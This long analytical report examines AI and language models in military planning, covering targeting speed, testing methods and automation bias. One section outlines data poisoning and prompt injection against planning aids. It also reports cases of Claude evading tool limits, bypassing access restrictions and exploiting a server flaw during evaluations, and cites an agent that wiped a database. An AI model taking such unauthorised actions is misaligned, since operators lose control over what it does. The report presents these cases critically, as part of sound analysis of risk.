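It is even uncertain which model was used during part of the campaign. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use. According to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*, Stanley said in a sworn statement that Maven also used xAI's Grok and had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The government filed the statement to defend an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. The quoted passages don't specify what Grok did in those 96 hours.

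None of these figures measures the quality of a decision. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many proposed targets officers rejected, how many strikes hit the wrong target, and how the same staff did without the tools. The Pentagon also reported that Maven's use of language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens in a day, but declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the models had produced. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that the system speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates. It does offer strong evidence of saved labour, reporting that about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023–24 matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000.

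In the campaign's worst known error, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day and killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence apparently never updated its records.

Defense One infers that the speed of targeting overwhelmed the people who should have checked the data. That may be right, but the record had been wrong for about ten years, so slower reviews had apparently missed the error too. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but also calls AI's role unclear. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A model might have detected the fence if it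 merged every available source, but it would have passed the error on faster if it relied on the old record.

The 13,000 targets are also a measure of activity. Iran's launch rate comes closer to measuring progress. By 10 March, its drone attacks had fallen by 83% and its ballistic missile attacks by 90%, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told reporters. This drop is hard to interpret, because the CSIS air-campaign analysis suggests that the strikes had destroyed launchers and disrupted Iranian command, but also that Iran may have been saving its remaining weapons. A staff that considered only the effect of the strikes could greatly underestimate how many missiles Iran had left.

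Maven can reportedly use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes. But a damage report can show that a launcher is burning without showing whether its loss brings the war closer to an end. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, similarly complains that the campaign was operationally excellent but had no clear mechanism linking its targets to the war's aims. No model can supply that link if the government has not decided on its aims.

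### Tracking cargo at Transportation Command

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, provides the clearest public example of using AI to follow a joint operation. When the war began, it put data scientists and engineers beside the operators in its operations centre. They had to deliver a first working version of each tool within 24 hours, and built about 33 applications in two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

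One tool searched incoming State Department cables for anything that might affect the command's work, such as a country restricting military flights over its territory. Another summarised the past day's movements, including how many were late. General Randall Reed, the commander, could get that summary in about 15 seconds. Ryan Samuelson, the command's data chief, told Vincent that the same job used to take four or five people several hours.

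These are good jobs for a model, because someone can check a count of late flights against the records and neither job involves choosing a target. The public figures cover speed and the number of applications, not accuracy. The cable tool is riskier, because if it leaves out one country's refusal, a planner who reads only the summary may route aircraft through closed airspace. The command could test for such omissions by having a person read a random sample of the cables the tool passed over.

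The old team may also have noticed things nobody asked about, such as that three late flights had the same cause. The answer to the general's question, "What happened in the last 24 hours?", won't necessarily include that. A follow-up question might bring it out, if someone thinks to ask it.

Reed relies more on preparation than on fast responses to handle disruption. He said in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) that the command never plans around "a single point of success". During the war it sent aircraft and other assets through alternative ports and airfields, and spread its fuel over more locations. These options amount to branches, and a tool can find the right moment to use one. But a quicker warning helps much less if no second airfield has fuel.

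### Agent Network and NATO's Maven

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, and states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The department's website describes uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The project therefore covers the full range of work from planning to attack, which public accounts of the Iran war tend to merge.

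The promise about autonomy leaves many questions unanswered. An agent that scans thousands of reports and presents three options has chosen what the commander sees, even if it never selects a target.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes critics with other concerns. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This argument applies best to a model working alone, since an agent can pass a calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, worries more about a confident agent with no log and no person responsible for its decisions, and cites one that wiped a company's live database. A defence official outside the project says that tracking every agent's performance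 is a major challenge.

There is little public evidence of how Agent Network performs. The Pentagon set July as the deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

NATO's Maven has been fully operational since June and can run various AI models, including ones from Mistral and Meta. Rozouvan reports that NATO added more than 50 applications in 2025. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the project's director said it had more than 10,000 users.

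NATO says the system automated scripting and the opposing force's responses during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. This helps the people who run an exercise, but it doesn't test whether a headquarters notices a failed assumption sooner or changes its plan more wisely.

NATO has found a practical way to keep targeting separate from other work. If a nation supplies an image marked "not for targeting", software can tag it to keep it out of the targeting tools while other staff can still use it. This is more dependable than asking tired officers to remember the restriction, provided someone applied the right tag. A similar tag could show when someone last confirmed what a building was used for.

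### Whether a faster cycle wins

Each side in a war repeatedly observes, decides and acts. The argument for speed is that if one side completes this cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists and eventually loses control of events. Cooper made a version of this argument when he said that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

The argument for speed is strongest where minutes matter and the choices are simple. A ship under missile attack gains a great deal from a warning ten seconds earlier. The argument is weaker for a campaign, because it assumes that the opponent needs to keep up. Iran could not match the pace of American strikes, yet after three weeks CSIS saw few signs that Iran wanted a ceasefire, and in late April the Strait of Hormuz was still disrupted. A government that aims to hold out and make shipping dangerous can act slowly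 and still hurt its opponent.

Faster staff work also does little to shorten the cycle when other steps take much longer. Suppose reports from the island take six hours to arrive, staff work takes two, the commander takes one, and the ships need 30 hours to cross. The cycle lasts 39 hours, and an agent that did all the staff work instantly would shorten it by about 5%. In the Iran campaign, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this to aircraft maintenance and crew rest, and thinks new targets probably came more slowly too, because people had to identify and validate them.

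If the facts are out of date, a faster cycle mostly produces wrong decisions sooner. It can also correct them sooner if the results come back quickly and the mistake is reversible, as with a convoy that can turn round. The strike on the school could not be undone, so checking the building again was worth more than acting quickly.

When options arrive faster than officers can examine them, the headquarters can add reviewers, have the agent show fewer options, or shorten the checks. Of the three, shortening the checks can most easily happen without anyone deciding to do it. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval of targets could become "a mere formality".

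Frequent changes are also hard on the people who carry out the order. If the estimate for the gearbox moves from 30 hours to 26 and then to 34, an agent could draft three new timetables in a morning. Each would make escorts, port crews and tanker captains revise their own plans. The staff should set a threshold below which a new estimate doesn't change the order.

A faster staff can instead let the commander decide later. Suppose the engineers will open the gearbox at hour 8, and only then know whether the ship will be 30 hours late or 90. The other three ships finish loading at hour 12. If the staff needs six hours to rewrite the order, the commander has to choose by hour 6, before the inspection. If it needs one hour, the commander can hear the result first and still have three hours to decide.

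## Reliability: what has to be tested, and how well it is tested now

Before a headquarters gives a language model a regular job in planning, it needs to know how often the model will do that job properly. The White House directive on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) uses the word more broadly, to include security and the handling of unexpected input. For a planning aid, reliability has five parts: accuracy, consistency, calibration, robustness and availability.

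### The parts of reliability

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. A list needs two measures of accuracy, the share of its entries that are correct and the share of the real items that it includes. Suppose an order contains 50 tasks and a model lists 45, of which 44 are real. About 98% of the entries are correct, but the model has found only 88% of the tasks. An officer who checks each entry on the list will find the false one but not the six missing tasks.

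A consistent model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot which military material it could usefully summarise. On another day, its answer also included field exercises and even virtual-reality simulations, for no apparent reason. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is long outdated, but newer models also changed their advice between runs in the nuclear benchmark. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three runs is right about 97% of the time. But if the error comes from an outdated port survey in the prompt, all three runs will probably repeat it.

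Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two models each make 200 statements about ports and give a confidence level for every statement.

| Stated confidence | Statements | Right, model A | Right, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| 65% | 100 | 65 | 80 |
| **Total** | **200** | **160** | **160** |

Both models are 80% accurate with an average confidence of 80%, but B is overconfident by 15 points in one group and underconfident by 15 in the other. If the staff has time to check only the less confident half and corrects every error there, A's output still contains 5 wrong statements and B's contains 20.

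Researchers often summarise this with the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps across groups, weighted by size:

ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of statements in a group and N is the total. The result is 0 for A and 0.15 for B. A model that gave every statement 80% confidence and got 80% of them right would also score 0, but its confidence would not help anyone decide what to check.

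Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change, even to ones the designers did not intend. A tester can change something irrelevant, such as the order of the annexes, and check that the answer stays the same. The tester should also change something that matters, such as the depth of the harbour, and check that the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on its training instead of the documents.

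Availability means that the tool works when the staff needs it. Suppose the tool depends on a model, a network link and a database, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All three would be working at once only about 86% of the time, so the staff would be without the tool for about 34 hours of a ten-day operation. An opponent who can jam the link will do it when the staff needs the tool most. If the headquarters keeps a small local model as a fallback, it has to test that model separately.

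A staff can also lose its supplier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that the Pentagon was rapidly moving its classified work to other companies' models. After such a change, someone has to retest every prompt and agent that staffs built around the old model. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on. But they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year, so the government itself can take a working model away from a staff.

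### Why plans are hard to test

Headquarters carry out few of the plans they write, and even an executed plan is weak evidence of whether it was the best choice. Separate sailings to the island had a 10% chance of losing a ship. They would usually lose none, so the riskier option would look right, and nobody would see how the rejected convoy would have done.

Small numbers make this worse. If a tool produces ten plans without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a tool that bad would get through ten plans unharmed about one time in twenty:

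(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the same standard, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row.

Evaluators also have no single right plan to mark against, which was the problem with using the students' brief as the answer key at the army's staff college.

Real planning data are mostly secret. They also come in different formats and at different levels of classification, which makes them hard to collect (Pfaff and Hickey, 2025, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies into Common Operating Picture*). Outside researchers therefore invent planning documents, which are probably tidier than a headquarters' real files.

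Evaluators usually compare models using a benchmark, which CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* defines as shared data combined with a metric. Once the questions are public, a model may have seen them in training. In July, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform should reduce the problem in the areas it covers.

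Exercises can provide realistic tasks, but their networks usually work and their data may be unusually clean, as in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment. The UK Ministry of Defence requires testers to analyse how the test environment differs from the one where the system will be used, and to reduce the effects of those differences, before relying on the results.

### What a headquarters can test

Much of a planning aid's work has checkable answers. To test extraction, testers can take old orders, have two planners agree on the tasks in each, and count the tasks the model finds, misses and invents. To test arithmetic, they can use a program that generates thousands of convoy problems with different speeds, distances and berths, and automatically marks the model's answers.

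Testers need to check both whether the passages a brief cites support its claims and whether the brief accurately reflects the important passages in its sources.

Testing whole plans requires expert judgement. Several planners can rate a mixture of human and machine plans without knowing who wrote which. The organisers should first put every plan into the same template, because a model's style can reveal which plans it wrote. They can also hide a known flaw in some of the plans, such as a convoy that needs four berths at a port with one. If the raters miss the flaw, their high marks for the other plans are little evidence that those plans are sound.

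*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising such evidence around explicit claims about a system, and maintaining it while the system is in use. A headquarters can test a claim such as "The tool finds 95% of the tasks stated in an order", whereas "The tool supports mission analysis" is too vague for any test to disprove.

### Current error rates

Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented answers up to 94% of the time. These results are good reasons not to rely on a chatbot's memory for facts such as a harbour's depth. But the models tested are now old, and results on short questions are weak evidence of how reliably a model works from documents it is given.

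The mission-analysis benchmark by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues is newer and closer to staff work. The briefs it evaluated failed mainly through omissions, so a headquarters that checked only for hallucinations could approve a tool that regularly leaves out information the commander needs.

That benchmark didn't test retrieval from a large collection. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 90% of the time, only 81% of answers are right, but a test of the model alone would show 90%. The search has to be tested on the headquarters' own files, including duplicates and superseded versions.

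The latest public accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The test measured image recognition, so its results do not show how reliable language models are, and the gap may have closed since then. But it gave people and software the same task, unlike the mission-analysis benchmark.

### Planted documents and agents that go too far

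An opponent can attack a planning aid by planting false information in what it reads, such as a public notice that overstates the depth of the island's harbour. If several websites copy the notice, a retrieval tool may find five documents that agree and present the depth as well supported, though all five have the same origin. An opponent can also hide instructions in a document, a technique called prompt injection. This can work because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a report as an instruction.

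*JSP 936* requires projects to analyse both corrupted training data and misleading input, and to record where data came from. In *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, written for NATO commanders, Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026) list manipulation and deception among AI's weaknesses. A headquarters can limit the damage by confirming important facts from an independent source, and by preventing any agent that reads outside documents from sending messages or changing orders.

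Agents can exceed their task even when no adversary interferes with them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

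In planning, even a small action of this kind could do harm. An agent that needs berth times might submit a request through the harbour's live booking system, and so reveal the operation. Its timetable could still be accurate, so testers have to check the log of the agent's actions as well as its answer. Giving the agent a copy of the data, with no connection to the live system, prevents this mistake.

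A Senate bill would require companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million to report worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon within seven days of finding it to be material, and security incidents such as model theft within 72 hours (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon would learn about problems that suppliers had noticed, but these reports wouldn't replace tests on military work.

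### The American case for speed

In its AI Acceleration Strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set by law. The department lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants obstacles removed.

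It argues that military AI is a race in which old models are a handicap, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same case in a speech, calling barriers such as test and evaluation "operational risks".

Delay does cause harm. Kane and Chaudhry report that permission to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while leading models change every few months. A staff that waits gets an obsolete model, and makes its own mistakes in the meantime. But the memorandum offers no evidence that its ranking of the risks holds for planning. A relief staff loses little by using a model two months old, but if an update makes its extraction tool miss restraints, the staff could send ships into the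 opponent's waters.

The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June, makes both adoption and assurance national policy. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Officials have to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The January strategy set the target of deploying new models within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum also mandates this, but its text contains no such rule.

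Their main criticism still holds despite that mistake. The memorandum orders testing methods but doesn't fund the tests or name an office to run them. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Its two most recent directors warned in War on the Rocks that September that the Pentagon was losing experienced testers while speeding up innovation. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for all three. The department relies heavily on suppliers' tests of their own products.

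Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up the security check of whether software endangers the network, and keeping a separate test of whether it does its job. Separating the two is sensible. Their argument that officers will refuse tools they don't trust is less convincing. More than a million people already use GenAI.mil, so officers may well trust tools that nobody has tested for their particular work.

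Thirty days is enough for some tests. A computer can run three hundred extraction or arithmetic problems overnight if someone has prepared them in advance. Having experts rate three hundred complete plans would take far longer, and a new model could arrive before they finished. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, proposed training people to test AI inside units because a central facility would be too slow in a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends Pentagon-led tests that continue after purchase. A headquarters could combine the two ideas by running a central set of tests on its own files whenever the model changes.

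### British and NATO rules

British rules require more evidence before use. Under *JSP 936*, a project must set performance targets for a defined operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new, because a model can lose one ability while gaining another. AI bought from a company must meet the same standard as the ministry's own. If a system in use goes outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until someone has reviewed it. For important or risky decisions, however, *JSP 936* only recommends a check by a subject expert.

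A general chatbot fits these rules badly because its operating context is almost any text. "Help with planning" is too broad to test, but "extract the tasks from an English-language order" is narrow enough. Where AI replaces or supplements an existing method, the project must also consider that method's performance targets. For mission analysis, this would mean measuring how much human staffs miss.

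Britain's strict rules don't prove that it tests better. The UK Ministry of Defence calls its directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", and many of the supporting tools were still in development when it appeared. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines practical difficulties in applying the directive. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that Britain's recent spending measures have not yet produced a way to buy AI safely at the pace operations require.

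NATO relies partly on self-assessment. Under the plan for its AI review board, project owners periodically assess their own compliance with NATO's principles for responsible use, and will have to meet a certification standard once one is issued. The alliance also has an innovation badge, which NATO officials stress is not a certification. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* calls it assurance from a trusted party that a product performs as described in specific uses, so a badge earned for summarising reports would give a planner no reason to trust the same product with a convoy timetable.

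## Whether people catch the model's errors

Some wrong answers will reach the staff however thoroughly a headquarters tests a model, and most rules on military AI count on a person to catch them. People can fail at this in opposite ways. Automation bias makes them rely on a tool more than its accuracy justifies, so they follow its wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. For example, a planner might copy the model's 20-hour crossing into the timetable, or never ask about the crane because the brief didn't mention it. Undue distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion, makes people reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgement, as when a planner ignores a correct warning about the single berth because software produced it.

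### Acting, intervening and signing

The strictest form of oversight requires a person to act before anything happens, while a looser form lets the system go ahead unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems can work either way. They can identify threats and leave the operator to fire, or fire by themselves unless the operator halts them.

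An agent that changes convoy timings could draft a new timetable and wait for the operations officer to release it, or send the timetable unless the officer objects within ten minutes. If the officer is on the telephone for those ten minutes, the ships keep the old timetable in the first case and follow an unchecked one in the second. An officer who signs the timetable without examining it has the same formal power as one who must release it.

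Most policy is based on the assumption that human review makes an unreliable tool safe. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. Training covers only one of the four things a reviewer needs.

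| The reviewer needs | In the island operation | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three hours to check the order | The order must go out in 20 minutes |
| Knowledge | Experience of how fast crews unload ships | The reviewer is an artillery officer |
| Independent information | The port's own report | The reviewer has only the model's summary of it |
| Authority to refuse | Power to hold the order until someone corrects it | The commander has promised the order by six o'clock |

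It is easy to overlook that a person who catches an error may lack the authority to get it corrected. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. The organisation believed the software despite substantial evidence against it, so a manager who knew the accounts were wrong could do little.

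*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and calls for certification before the government signs a contract. That is true of a display that hides its sources, but a headquarters can still decide who the reviewers are and how much time they get.

### Two air-defence disasters

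During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified allied aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. Army guidance had made the automatic mode the default, training was mostly rote drills, and the system had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. But in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in the mode that required a person to act, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who concluded that such a system, with a badly trained crew, is "de facto a fully automated system".

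The Navy taught its Aegis crews to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the crew's error as undue distrust of Aegis, but the earlier account by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita suggests that the crew never took in what it showed. If so, more trust in Aegis might not have saved the airliner.

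*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces both disasters further back, to the way the military buys and develops software. In another Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A more alert operator could not have corrected the loss of precision. Similarly, if a developer builds a planning tool that doesn't show the date of the port survey it used, the reviewer has little to check.

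### Experiments on advice from machines

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who were not chosen for military experience. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these ten, they gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

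People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice and little ability to review it.

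Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

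The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the civilians 52%. Five rounds measure skill only roughly, so part of the remaining gap could still be due to a difference in skill. Military training may explain the rest, but the study can't show that it does.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which would make undue distrust far more common than automation bias. These figures are doubtful because the analysis apparently includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser. That should give about 524 trials with AI advice, including wrong advice and advice that matched the cadet's answer, and the analysis covers nearly all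 of them (516).

Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The advice was equally likely to be right under either label, so the cadets were trusting the label, though the researchers regard this as well-judged trust. A headquarters that calls a tool "tested" should therefore say what the test covered.

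Serving personnel can be more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study.

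Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, which seemed to show the reverse, were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. In any case, a reviewer can approve fewer of a machine's proposals without being able to tell which ones are wrong, for example by rejecting half of them at random.

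In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels like those an AI system would add. The researchers suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw for themselves, but a planner reading a summary of a 200-page order has nothing similar to look at.

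### Experiments with language models

None of those experiments used a language model, but the three in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did. The paper doesn't describe its 1,372 participants as military. They solved reasoning problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give right answers on some problems and wrong answers on others.

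In the first experiment, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* puts accuracy with wrong advice at about 31%, which implies about 46% for people working alone. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, and those who enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to.

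The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. This is consistent with accuracy falling by only 15 points, because many people didn't consult the chatbot on a given problem, and many would have got the problem wrong anyway.

In an experiment closer to military work, people largely ignored the model. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistant that the company CAE had connected to its simulation. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a site against five or fourteen threats in ten minutes, with and without the assistant. Its suggestions were credible, but people handled the threats no better or faster with it, and it distracted them, especially when they were busy. Ten participants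 are too few to detect a small benefit.

The Army War College tried language models with serving staff officers from a theatre army headquarters. Military Strategy Magazine reports that the models calculated unreliably, couldn't really reason about geography and lost track of earlier material. Reviewers at the operational level would have to catch these faults, but the magazine doesn't report how many the officers missed.

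### Why language models are harder to check

An older decision aid might label a dot on a screen "hostile", while a language model would also give a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons can help a reviewer who knows the subject, but a model can write equally convincing ones for a wrong answer.

Errors are also harder to catch when everyone's drafts share a style. An experienced chief of plans knows which major is careful about fuel and which one guesses, but if both use the same model, their drafts look alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist, says this removes "signals about who the author is" in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026).

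Officers can also ask a language model about almost anything. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this versatility spreads over-reliance to tasks that older research did not cover. A Patriot crew can learn one system's typical mistakes, but a planner may ask the same model about fuel, maritime law and tides in one morning, and good answers about fuel are poor evidence that its answers about tides are right. At the Marine staff college, students turned to the model most readily outside their own field, where they were least able to check its answers.

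Better models may also make people less watchful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, if a model gets 10% of its facts wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 1% of the facts in the final order will be wrong. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but reviewers relax and catch only 60% of the errors, 0.8% will still be wrong. The model's error rate would fall by four-fifths, but the error rate in the final order would fall by only one-fifth.

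### Remedies

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that make users weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

The simplest remedy of the first kind is to form a view before seeing the model's answer. A logistics officer, for example, would write down an expected unloading rate before opening the brief, which takes little time and gives the officer a figure to compare with the model's. But participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and civilians still gave in to wrong AI advice nearly a fifth of the time. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much answering first helps. An officer who has no idea how fast ships unload will gain little from writing down a guess.

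The evidence on showing sources is mixed. In the Israeli study, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They also made people less reluctant to follow the system, which helps only if the system is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research that supports designs that make users verify an answer independently. According to that research, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A planner would probably find a link to the exact line of the port survey more useful than a paragraph explaining the model's answer, but neither would reveal a task that the model left out.

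Trainers can also plant errors in practice orders and see whether reviewers find them. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which they paid people for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. This raised performance, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy. Planted errors might work better because reviewers would learn which kinds of mistake to look for. Some of the planted errors should be omissions.

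Planting errors also measures what share of errors reviewers catch, which the earlier calculation for a 400-fact order assumed was 90%. A team that finds 18 of 20 planted errors has scored 90%, but with so few errors its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The headquarters would need to repeat the exercise to narrow that range, and to keep the altered copies well away from real orders.

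A second, independent staff estimate should catch more errors. If two teams each independently miss 20% of errors, only 4% will get past both. But independence is hard to get. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft in an Aegis engagement, but the Vincennes crew shared the same stress and the same warnings of an Iranian attack. Two planning teams that start from one model's summary will likewise share its omissions. To avoid this, the second team has to work from the original documents, ideally without having seen the first team's answer. Most headquarters lack the resources to do this for a whole plan, but they could do it for the handful of figures the plan depends on, such as the unloading rate.

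### Losing the skill to check

Reviewing a model's work takes skills that people acquire by doing that work themselves. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. A flurry of alerts had confused them, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also report a concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills by giving them few chances to handle difficult situations. Automation had made flying much safer overall, so accidents can become less frequent even as a profession loses skill.

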